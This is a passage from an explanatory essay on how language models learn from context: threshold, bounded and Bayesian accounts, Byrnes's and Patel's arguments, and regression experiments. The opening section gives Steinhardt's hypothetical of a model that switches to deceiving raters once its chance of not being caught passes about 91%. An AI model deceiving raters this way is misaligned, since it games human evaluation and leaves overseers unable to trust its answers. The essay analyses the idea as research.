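A small improvement in an ability can cause a large change in behaviour. Steinhardt's example is a model whose answers people rate from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6, a deceptive answer earns 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that someone catches earns 1. If $p$ is the chance of getting away with it, deception pays when

$$6.5p + 1(1-p) > 6$$

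or when $p$ is above about 91%. A model that improves from 90% to 92% would go from never deceiving to always deceiving, although its skill had barely changed. Steinhardt notes that the real shift would be smoother, because the chance of success differs from one question to the next.

Learning on the job could follow the same pattern. Suppose employers will let a model work unsupervised only if it gets 95% of cases right after reading a month of records. A model that improves from 94% to 96% would suddenly become useful to all of them. If standards varied between employers, adoption would spread more gradually. A forecaster who looked only at adoption could mistake a sudden rise for a leap in learning ability.

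The human precedent may also have been a jump in the effects of learning rather than in the ability to learn, if Pope is right that brains improved smoothly and culture released the benefits. That would support the overhang argument better than the idea of a learner that suddenly becomes stronger. A real jump in models' ability to learn could also go unnoticed for a while if people gave them only short tasks and discarded the results.

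### What the view predicts

If a stronger learner appears inside models, they should improve at many unrelated tasks at about the same time, including tasks for which nobody added training data. The improvement should be largest on long tasks where a model can build on its own earlier work. On such tasks, the second half of a long record of that work should at some point help more than the first half did. Pope's account instead predicts that the range of tasks models can do will depend on the range of their training data.

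Trends from weaker models would also give poor warning. In the example above, someone who extrapolated from the first 100 bits of training would expect 5 bits per situation at 200 bits, but the actual figure is 10. On the overhang argument, the rise would come at a more identifiable moment, when developers give models a way to keep what they learn. A model with six months in a job should then outperform an identical copy that started that morning, even if both had the same documents.

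Years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against the view, because nobody has said where the threshold lies. Stronger evidence against it would be models that already use one lesson to find the next throughout long tasks in many fields, and still improve no faster than before.

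## The view that it is bounded by what training has already taught

People who hold the steady-growth or threshold view expect a model with fixed weights to learn things from its context that its training didn't contain. Those who hold the bounded view doubt that it will learn much this way. They think training text covers so much of what people have written down that a model could produce useful and surprising combinations of familiar ideas for years without learning a new one.

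The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in detail for such a limit in his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He says his argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent. Dwarkesh Patel reached a related conclusion three months later by a different route. He accepts that learning within a session could become very good, but doubts that companies can train it for most kinds of work or keep what it produces.

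### What Byrnes counts as learning

Byrnes takes his standard from systems that change their own weights, such as the deep Q network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero, which learned board games in 2017 by playing against itself. Each has one rule for choosing the next move and another for adjusting its weights so that later moves are better. Such systems can start from random weights and reach expert play without copying experts, and they build later skills on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way.

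He complains that people often discuss continual learning as if the problem were forgetting. If a model forgets what a user told it last week, a longer context window or a searchable file of notes will help. But twenty years in a field give a person new ways of thinking as well as new information, so no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. Nor would any context window turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

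One reader asked why a system shouldn't count as learning if it could fill a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes replied with a story about Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given such a database and told to design a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a safety limit for laser pulses, but he doesn't know what a laser, a nanosecond or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before he could use the database.

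Byrnes also tests Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" this way. Human geniuses who spent a hundred years in a sealed virtual world would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he thinks language models with very long context windows would not. He expects much less difference over a single minute, because people can't build new concepts in a minute either. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

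### Fixed weights imitating changing ones

Byrnes imagines a transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained to predict the moves of a deep Q network that is learning the Atari game Breakout. The training data covers the network's progress from random play to skilled play a million steps later. Training then stops, and the transformer plays alone, always making the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves. Byrnes says the transformer would not, and would not eventually do things absent from its training data, even if its context window held all ten million moves.

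Byrnes expects the same with people. A model may be good at imitating a man called Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the month of learning itself, or at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a subject missing from the training data.

Byrnes's reason is that training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can do with fixed weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, so it would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning procedure and run it. The deep Q network changed its weights millions of times, with each change depending on the ones before it, and a transformer would have to reproduce all of that in its activations. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where a large learning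 algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it, with real weight updates. He adds that even ambitious automated searches for new learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of choices, far fewer than it takes to write down a learning algorithm.

In the comments he extends the claim from imitation to reinforcement learning. That matters for forecasting, because companies now train their models with both.

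Some readers thought he had ruled out too much. One had built a small network that learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training examples were 50 steps long, but it kept learning up to the 100th step. So a network with fixed weights can imitate a learning procedure and continue past the length it trained on. But the method it copied needs little more than a running count and an average for each machine, so it is much simpler than a million updates to a large network.

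Byrnes grants the point in principle. If a model carried forward an internal state of a billion numbers, those numbers could stand in for the billion weights of some other learner. He doubts that training would ever produce such an arrangement, or that it would run without wasting an enormous amount of computing power. This is a claim about what is practical, and he supports it more with judgement than with proof. He is also sceptical of algorithm distillation, research that trains transformers on records of other systems learning, which a later section covers.

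Another reader had long argued that in-context learning alone would not be enough, but said this view had made their predictions worse overall. They now lean towards thinking small additions would be enough, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning. This matters for forecasting because even a real limit on in-context learning might be easy to get around.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

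In Byrnes's best-known illustration, a hypothetical company trains a language model on text from which it has removed linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices and vectors) and everything that depends on it. The company then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly, so the model has to extend the subject. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

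The difficulty, as he sees it, is that each concept is explained in terms of the others. A textbook sentence might use an elementary matrix to relate a matrix to the result of a row operation, which means nothing to someone who knows none of those terms. A student gets past this over weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads. When she returns to the sentence, she has begun to understand the things it describes, and she also understands the notes she has written. If she could send those notes back to herself before the course, they would help very little, because they would be just another textbook to her.

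A model with fixed weights is always in the earlier student's position. Each time it produces a token, it reads the books and its own notes "with fresh eyes". Byrnes thinks it would do no better with the working papers of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two nineteenth-century founders of the subject, even though those papers record how the ideas developed.

Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it, and removing linear algebra from texts on physics, statistics and computer graphics would be hard. If the filtered model failed, it might simply be weak at mathematics, so the experiment would also need to show that an otherwise identical model succeeds when its training text includes linear algebra. A later section covers experiments that limit the training text by date.

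Byrnes points to evidence available by early 2026. Companies were spending billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work reported that models got confused and fell back on familiar ideas, and mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Models also struggled most with complicated private code unlike anything on the internet. This evidence fits his view but has other possible explanations. Buying data could be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn the same thing again, and a model can lose track of a large body of code even if it knows every concept in it.

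### Why the number of layers matters

Under Byrnes's prediction lies an argument about how transformers compute. A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and a forward pass is one run through the stack to produce the next token. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activations at token $t$ in layer $\ell$. The model computes them from the layer below, at the same token and all earlier ones:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

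Information therefore moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model computes something at token 12 in layer 7, token 72 can use it only in layer 8 or above. A longer text lets the model compute more things in parallel, but a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers. One reader pointed out that, for the same reason, the number of training-like updates a transformer can imitate in one pass grows with its number of layers, not with the length of its context.

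Byrnes thinks that a model couldn't learn about eigenvectors from a textbook in its context, because they build on several earlier ideas and the model needs some of its layers to make sense of each new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 layers and needs 20 for each new concept. By layer 20 it has some idea of what a matrix is, and by layer 40 it can follow matrix multiplication. At layer 100 it reaches the fifth concept and has no layers left. Concepts already in the weights don't use up layers in this way.

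The main reply came from a commenter who thinks continued scaling could plausibly produce real continual learning. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token from the top layer goes back in at the bottom. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can therefore perform up to $T \times L$ sequential steps, so a thousand tokens of reasoning would give the 100-layer model 100,000 steps.

The commenter imagined a model that works out what a matrix is and writes down a clear explanation. The early layers can interpret the explanation quickly, and the cached activations for the full stop at the end may hold a rich summary of the idea, which later tokens can look up. The commenter argued that, for computing the next token, a changed cache isn't very different in principle from changed weights.

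Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give this comparison a mathematical form. Within a layer, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $a$ be what attention delivers for the current token without some piece of context, and $a + \delta$ what it delivers with it. In the simplest case,

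$$W(a+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\, a^\top}{a^\top a}\right)a$$

Adding the context has exactly the same effect on this token as leaving it out and changing the weights. This supports the commenter's point that there is little distinction between the two. But the equation holds for any $\delta$, useful or not, and the implied change is the simplest possible kind. The change also depends on $a$, so it differs from token to token and doesn't last. The equation therefore doesn't show that a context can achieve what millions of real updates do.

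Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a case that falls between cache and weights. To reduce the memory needed to serve long documents, the Stanford group trains a small key-value cache on a document in advance, instead of filling a larger one by running the model once over the document. The model's weights can stay as they are, but the cache is adjusted over many rounds, so the number of layers doesn't limit how it is made. This suggests a clearer version of Byrnes's argument, in which the number of dependent adjustments behind a set of values matters more than whether engineers call them weights or activations.

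### Byrnes's answer, and what remains in dispute

Byrnes doesn't think written reasoning solves the problem, because to the model it is just more text. The textbooks already explain that a matrix can represent a transformation of space. Adding the model's own notes makes the text longer, but the model still has only one forward pass in which to understand enough of it to write a useful next token. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra.

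Another reader described the weakness of written reasoning more precisely. Everything the model has worked out in its top layers has to pass through its choice of a single token, which discards most of the detail. The lowest layers of the cache contain little more than the words themselves, and the richer layers are available only to the layers above them. The commenter who defended written reasoning agreed with this description but thought models might manage anyway.

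The disagreement is about $c(n)$, the number of layers a model needs to use the $n$th new concept in a chain, given the best possible notes. Byrnes in effect says that $c(n)$ keeps rising, because each pass has to rebuild the earlier concepts before it can use the latest one. If each concept takes 20 layers, $c(n) = 20n$, and a 100-layer model stops at five concepts. The commenter thinks that good notes could keep $c(n)$ below 100 however long the chain becomes, but neither of them has measured it.

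Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write such notes. The commenter suggested rewarding analogies suited to the model's own early layers, several attempts at each explanation, and switching to another explanation when one isn't working. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a training scheme of this sort, which would score a model on how well its notes help with later tasks. These would include both similar and dissimilar tasks, so that the model also learns when to ignore the notes. A length penalty would keep the notes from outgrowing the context window but might make them too dense for people to read. The scheme was untested when it was proposed.

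The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. By the end, they thought it a bit less likely that a sufficiently good explanation exists. But they noted that people also developed linear algebra slowly and messily, through a handful of important contributions, so an inefficient process might be enough.

They also questioned how much new understanding valuable work requires. AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, so a model might automate much of it without learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes made a compatible point when another reader asked how models can complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, which would seem to require learning. He replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which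 would take about a hundred years of reading day and night, could do those tasks without learning anything new. If that is right, models could do a great deal of economically important work even if the limit is real.

### Patel's version

Patel's argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) doesn't rely on a limit inside the forward pass. He begins with the case, close to Amodei's, that learning within a session will be enough. During training, models need about a million times as much data as people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Learning within a session has been improving with more reinforcement learning, and a long enough context window could hold an employee's first six months of work.

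Patel's doubt about training starts with computer use. As of June 2026, models were improving more slowly at it than at coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. He mentions the shortage of good image data and the space that video takes up in a context window, but thinks people underrate another cause. As well as being easy to check, a task has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point. A company can train a model to code by giving a thousand copies the same program with a missing feature, but it can't send a thousand copies through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Companies can build imitations of common websites and applications, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects AI systems to take over that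 work eventually, and expects computer use to improve quickly once they do.

Nobody can build an equivalent simulation of an election, a court case or a new company. The result may take months or years, and no one can rerun the 1948 Senate race in Texas a thousand times to see which decision won it. In such fields a model would have to learn from a few experiences that never repeat. AI companies are betting that enough practice on replayable tasks will produce a learner that can also handle tasks that can't be replayed. Patel says whether this will work is an open empirical question, which a later section takes up. His own evidence against it is slight. Amodei has remarked that models may do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on, and Patel takes this as a hint that skills don't carry over well from short tasks to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

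Small local skills cause a similar problem. In his December 2025 essay, Patel described a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel replied that it wouldn't be worth building a separate training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for every other small task. A reader of the essay answered that AI systems could do this work collectively. Tens of thousands of copies could notice a missing skill, gather data and build practice environments themselves, and learn new jobs faster than people even if they needed a thousand times more data. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, since no one can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Elections and new companies might be exceptions for the same reason.

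Patel's other doubt is whether the learning lasts. He had earlier described writing an essay with a model whose suggestions became good only after he had rewritten about four paragraphs and shown it the results. The model lost its sense of his style when the session ended. Mowshowitz called this a "Skill Issue" and thought Patel could have put far more work into his tools. Better notes may well be enough to preserve a writing style. They are less likely to be enough to preserve what millions of copies learn in millions of workplaces, which Patel considers the most valuable data a company could have. He estimates that 30 to 50% of AI companies' computing power goes into running models for users and does almost nothing to improve them.

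Patel argues that companies can't solve this by letting the cache grow with every user, because it would become too large and because people don't learn by storing experience exactly. They compress it, and he thinks that compression helps them generalise. The rare person who can recall a table of random numbers years later has a memory more like a model's memory of its context. Patel's view here is close to Byrnes's, since putting experience into the weights would change what a model understands as well as how long it remembers.

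### What the view predicts

If Byrnes is right, longer contexts and better notes should keep helping models with facts, preferences and new combinations of familiar ideas. They should help much less when a task depends on a chain of unfamiliar concepts. Performance should fall as the chain gets longer, even if all the material fits in the context window. Extra written reasoning should not restore performance, but training on the same material should. If a model that had never been trained on linear algebra could extend the subject from textbooks alone, that would be strong evidence against him.

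Patel's version predicts that models will improve fastest in fields where companies can replay a task thousands of times, and that computer use will catch up once realistic imitations of websites become cheap. Skills such as running a business or winning a lawsuit should lag behind. A model that has done a job for a year should have no lasting advantage over a new copy unless its weights are updated on that experience. Steady improvement in fields that nobody can simulate, without weight updates from deployment, would be evidence against his view.

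Neither version implies that AI progress as a whole will level off. Byrnes expects somebody to eventually invent a real continual learning algorithm that updates weights in the ordinary way. In December 2025, Patel guessed that AI companies would release something they called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

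## Does a model learn new tasks from context, or recognise tasks it already knows?

At its strictest, the bounded view is that the examples in a prompt only help a model find the right task among those it learned in training. If so, no amount of context will take the model beyond those tasks. If examples can also teach it a mapping that was not in its training, any limit must have another cause, such as the number of layers, which Byrnes stresses. Researchers have developed an account of each process, and since 2021 they have tried to separate the two with invented languages, regression problems and deliberately wrong labels.

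### Choosing among known tasks

Most documents keep to one theme. A biography gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers it is reading a biography will predict the rest better. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) call such a theme a concept and argue that a model infers one from a few-shot prompt in the same way. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, the model infers that the concept is people's nationalities and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

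The inference follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Write $\theta$ for a possible task, $D$ for the examples in the prompt and $x_{\text{test}}$ for the new case. For a finite list of tasks,

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, D) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D), \qquad p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)$$

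The prediction is a weighted average over every task on the list. Each task's weight is its prior $p(\theta)$, which reflects how common the task was in training, multiplied by $p(D \mid \theta)$, which measures how well the task fits the examples.

In the example of the mislabelled film reviews, suppose the model considers only two tasks, ordinary labels and reversed labels. It gives reversal a prior probability of 0.01, and 5% of the labels in either task are errors. A glowing review is then marked "negative" with probability 0.95 if the labels are reversed and 0.05 if they are ordinary, so each such example multiplies the odds of reversal by 19.

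| Reversed examples so far | Odds of reversal | Probability of reversal | Probability of "negative" for a new glowing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 19 to 99 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 361 to 99 | 78% | 76% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 99 | 99% | 94% |

The model's answer changes between the first example and the second, although it already knew both tasks. A score that climbs steeply with the number of examples therefore does not prove that the model is learning a new task.

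If reversal is missing from the list, its prior is zero and stays zero however many times it is multiplied by 19, which is the bounded view. But a model that starts by assigning reversal a one-in-a-billion chance reaches 94% after eight examples. So it matters a great deal whether training leaves an unfamiliar task with zero probability or just a very small one.

Xie and colleagues assumed that the training data already covered the prompt's task. They proved that predictions then approach the best possible accuracy as examples are added, provided each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the confusing jumps between unrelated examples. They also tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts with different rules for which token follows which. A small transformer trained on this text could learn from a prompt and did better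 with more and longer examples, but it failed on prompts from five new concepts.

That failure fits the bounded view, but the model was trained on only five concepts. It can store the rules for all five, so training gives it little pressure to learn a method that would work for a sixth. Xie and colleagues also suggest how their assumption might be relaxed. If a model represents a task as a combination of parts, such as a meaning and a format, it might handle a combination that never occurred in training.

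The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work by other researchers that loosens several of the assumptions. One result shows that the prediction error is at most $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components in the mixture that generates the text and $\tau$ is the length of the context. If each component is a task, a model that knows a million tasks needs only twice as much context as one that knows a thousand to get the same guarantee. A model that only recognised tasks could therefore still be very capable.

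### Running a learning procedure

The rival account is that the model has a general method for working out a mapping from examples, and applies it to mappings it has never seen. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) gave this idea its first clear test in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, only on linear regression. For each prompt they drew a new random list of 20 numbers, $w$, and some random inputs $x$ of the same length, and computed each output as $y = w^\top x$. The model saw the pairs of inputs and outputs one after another and had to predict the next output.

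Twenty examples are enough to determine $w$ exactly. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of about 1, the model's average squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Garg and colleagues then checked whether the model could be reusing a $w$ from its training. It was trained on 32 million versions of $w$, but even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. Another model, trained on only 10,000 versions, reached a similarly low error, although its best match would have left an error of about 0.5. The models must therefore have been working out $w$ from the prompt.

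Transformers could also learn harder families of functions this way, including small neural networks and decision trees. They needed fewer examples to learn decision trees than two standard methods designed for the purpose. They performed fairly well when the test problems differed somewhat from the training problems, for instance when the researchers added noise to the outputs.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared similar models with textbook methods. Without noise, the predictions of a 16-layer transformer closely matched ordinary least squares, which picks the $w$ with the smallest squared error. As the researchers varied the noise and the depth of the model, its predictions shifted from one textbook method to another. One of these was ridge regression, which also penalises large values of $w$:

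$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ holds the example inputs, $y$ holds their outputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The largest models came close to the best Bayesian prediction. The researchers could also read an estimate of $w$ from the activations in the later layers, an early sign that the models were using the method internally.

Ridge regression gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule when the entries of $w$ come from a bell curve centred on zero and the outputs are noisy. A model can therefore run a learning procedure and follow Bayes' rule at the same time, so the two accounts are partly compatible. They differ on whether a model trained on some tasks averages over only those tasks or over a much wider family. The transformer that Xie and colleagues trained behaved as if it averaged over five tasks, whereas ridge regression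 in effect averages over every possible $w$.

### One attention layer as one step of learning

A transformer needs surprisingly little machinery to learn in this way, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the method that trains neural networks. It repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a regression starts with $w$ at zero, takes one step of size $\eta$ using $N$ examples, and then makes a prediction. The result is

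$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^\top x_{\text{test}})$$

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. It leaves out softmax, which normally turns the match scores into proportions that add up to 1.

For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a new input of 3, the match scores are 3 and 6, and the outputs weighted by these scores sum to $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6 = 30$. Dividing a step size of 0.4 by the number of examples gives 0.2, so the prediction is $0.2 \times 30 = 6$, which continues the doubling pattern. A step size of 0.1 would give 1.5. The layer therefore needs a suitable step size, which training can build into its weights.

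Von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers of this kind on random regression problems, and the trained weights matched their construction. Models with several layers matched several steps of gradient descent, or outperformed them by also learning to correct for the shape of the error. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later, supporting proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best weights for a single layer perform one step of a refined gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained models mesa-optimisers, the term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced, because the models reduce an error of their own while they run.

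Each step uses up a layer, though, so the construction doesn't escape the limit on depth that Byrnes describes.

### How far this carries over to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what ordinary transformers do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, went further and argued that the regression studies offer little evidence about language models. The regression models were trained on millions of prompts in exactly the format of the test, while a language model picks up in-context learning from ordinary text. The construction also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the matrices in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B have a far smaller share of zeros.

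Their other main argument is that gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas a language model's answer can change when the same examples are reordered. They also compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's predictions differently. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their evidence counts against one procedure, but a language model could still be using another that depends on order.

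Some later results sound stronger than they are. Dherin and colleagues, who found that context has the same effect as a change to the weights (Section 4), also show that a series of such changes, one for each new token, has the form of gradient descent. But they point out that any series of changes can take that form if the error measure is chosen to suit it, and theirs does so even in an untrained model that learns nothing. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) draws a similar parallel with reinforcement learning for prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. Several language models did shift towards the kinds of answer that had scored well, although the parallel is exact only under simplifying conditions.

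A more direct approach is to give language models regression problems. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could predict outputs from lists of numerical examples about as well as standard statistical methods, and sometimes better, without special training. Some of this success could come from recognising familiar problems, since the formulas behind well-known test datasets have been public for decades. Whatever method the larger models use, the results show that regression from a prompt isn't limited to small models built for it.

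### Random and reversed labels

Experiments with random labels seemed at first to settle the question in favour of recognition. As the Stanford AI Lab recounts, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 language models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets. Correctly labelled examples improved the scores a good deal, but replacing each label with one drawn at random from the possible answers barely lowered them.

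Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by up to 16 percentage points, as did replacing the labels with random English words. The models seemed to use the examples to identify the kind of text and the possible answers, but to rely on training for the mapping between them. Razeghi and colleagues found a compatible result in arithmetic, where the language model GPT-J did much better on numbers that had appeared often in its training text.

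But these were mostly familiar tasks, and a capable learner should also ignore a few bad labels on a familiar task. In the worked example, a prompt with two ordinary and two reversed labels leaves the odds unchanged at 99 to 1 in favour of ordinary labels. The model would answer correctly even though it can learn the reversed task from three consistent examples. Results with random labels show that models don't need the pairing when they already know the task, but can't show that models are unable to use it.

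Consistently reversed labels are a better test. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), ran it on several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, while large ones could follow the reversed labels, even though they presumably knew the ordinary task better. The researchers also replaced the usual labels with unrelated ones such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to get the pairing from the prompt. Again, it was mainly the larger models that could do this. Pan and colleagues similarly reported that year that recognition alone gave reasonable scores in models of all sizes but didn't improve much with more examples, whereas task learning appeared in larger models and did improve with more examples.

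The 2022 result therefore describes part of what language models do, and a smaller part as they grow. Reversal is still very little to learn, because the prompt only has to settle one yes-or-no question. The training text of a large model also contains sarcasm, games of opposites and plenty of mislabelled data. A large model might have a higher prior for reversal, or it might learn more from each example. Comparing models of different sizes also doesn't establish whether size itself makes the difference. Tests on successive versions of one model, covered in a later section, are useful for this reason.

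A model needs more information from the prompt when the mapping is unusual. The Stanford AI Lab describes a test by the researcher Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 had to label sports as animals, vegetables as sports, and so on, which it did almost perfectly. The pairing clearly mattered here, since ordinary documents don't use those labels. The lab, which favours the Bayesian account, suggests that the model was combining familiar categories with the familiar operation of swapping labels. Four categories and four labels can be paired in 24 ways, so a model that knows how to swap labels needs less than five bits of information from the examples to identify the right pairing.

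### How many tasks training has to include

Nobody can list all the tasks covered by a language model's training. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on a controlled number of different regression tasks. With few tasks, a model behaved like the Bayesian recogniser. Its predictions were the best possible on the assumption that only those tasks existed, and it failed on new ones. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold, the model's predictions matched ridge regression and it solved new tasks well.

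In terms of the formula, the model above the threshold had a broader prior than its training data justified. It was trained on a finite set of tasks, so a perfect predictor of its training data would have given every other task a prior probability of zero. The transformer could generalise because it was not a perfect predictor in this sense. Gwern's argument about storage space would explain why it did so only when the number of training tasks was large.

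The new tasks in that experiment still came from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training leaves out a whole region of tasks. They treated each regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space. All the training tasks lay within some angle of a fixed direction, while the test tasks could lie in any direction, including the opposite one. They trained 12 models, with angles from 15° to 180°.

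Models with a training angle below about 120° did well inside their own region and worse outside it. Those above 120° did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite to the centre of the training region. A Bayesian recogniser could at best have chosen the nearest task from its own region. For a task at 175° and a training region that stops at 120°, that choice would be 55° off, and its average squared error would be

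$$2 - 2\cos 55^\circ \approx 0.85$$

The transformers' error was far smaller.

The threshold seems less impressive when measured by area. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, so models trained at the threshold had missed only a small part of the space. But area can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that angle covers 75% of directions. Models trained within 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions, already showed some ability outside their training region.

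Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks spread over different angles. Some models learned only the tasks they had trained on. Others could do new tasks inside the training region, and models trained on enough tasks with enough spread could do tasks outside it. Models with two, three and ten layers crossed the 120° threshold at about the same point, so at least in this small setting, how broadly a model learned depended on the variety of its training tasks rather than its depth.

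With only a few examples in the prompt, the specialised models beat ordinary least squares on their own kind of task because they started with better guesses. The general models lacked this advantage. A company that wants a model to pick up common office tasks from one or two examples may therefore get better results from a specialised model than from a more general one.

Goddard and colleagues also found similar thresholds, at somewhat different angles, with noisy data, with yes-or-no outputs, and with small neural networks instead of straight lines as the tasks. But they list experiments in which transformers failed to generalise. In one, by Hill and colleagues (2025), the test directions were at right angles to all the training directions. In work by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the relation between inputs and outputs changed between training and testing, and varied training didn't help much.

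### New tasks for large language models

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter studies large language models. He argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and that only experiments can show how well models learn this way. In his own experiments, he tried to separate in-context learning from memorisation and from the effects of wording, and varied how far the test cases differed from the examples.

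De Wynter found that the models learned from examples but had limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. With many examples, the choice of model and the phrasing of the prompt mattered less. Accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks, and it fell when the test cases came from a different distribution, especially when the prompt asked for written reasoning. He concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this isn't a robust general method.

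Those results are hard to reconcile with the strictest bounded view, since improvement with examples persisted after he had tried to account for memorisation. They also weaken the case for treating the regression studies as a description of language models, because a model that had found one general procedure should do about equally well on tasks with the same formal structure. Newer models may be more consistent than the ones he tested, but his results don't show how quickly consistency is changing.

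### New settings for a familiar form

The experiments support both processes, in proportions that depend on the task and on training. When a task is common in the training text, models mostly recognise it, and the labels in the prompt hardly matter. When the mapping from inputs to labels is arbitrary, larger models use the pairings in the prompt. Small transformers trained on a few tasks only recognise those tasks, but ones trained on many varied tasks of one type can learn new tasks of that type. Nobody has measured how much each process contributes when a leading language model does the kind of work people usually give it.

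In each successful case of learning, the weights plausibly already contain the form of the task, and the prompt fills in the details. The prompt supplies one yes-or-no answer for reversed labels, a rearrangement for Rong's categories, and 20 numbers for the regression problems. Even in the experiment by Goddard and colleagues, the tasks near the far pole are linear functions like all the others, so a model that has learned to fit linear functions has little left to learn.

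These experiments are enough to reject the claim that a model can do only the particular tasks it saw in training. They barely count against Byrnes's version of the bounded view, because he accepts that a model can combine what it knows in new ways and learn a modest amount, and denies only that it can build a long chain of new concepts. A student of linear algebra has to learn the form as well as the numbers, and none of these experiments required a model to do that.

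Variety in training can produce a method broader than the training data, which is encouraging for the steady-growth view. How much variety that takes for language is unknown. Researchers can measure a regression task's angle, but they have no agreed way to measure the distance between summarising a contract and diagnosing a fault in a pump, so a company can't yet tell whether its training data is varied enough to pass such a threshold.

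## Does the ability grow suddenly or gradually?

In-context learning can grow as a single model trains, as developers build larger models, or as a prompt gains examples. The steady-growth and threshold views are mostly about growth with model size, but the clearest recorded sudden changes occurred during a single model's training.

### How an induction head works

The best-understood of these changes is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Suppose a story begins "Zorvane Pell met a baker. Zorvane". Both names are invented, so nothing in the weights links them, yet a model with an induction head will predict "Pell". If each word and the full stop count as one token, the sequence looks like this:

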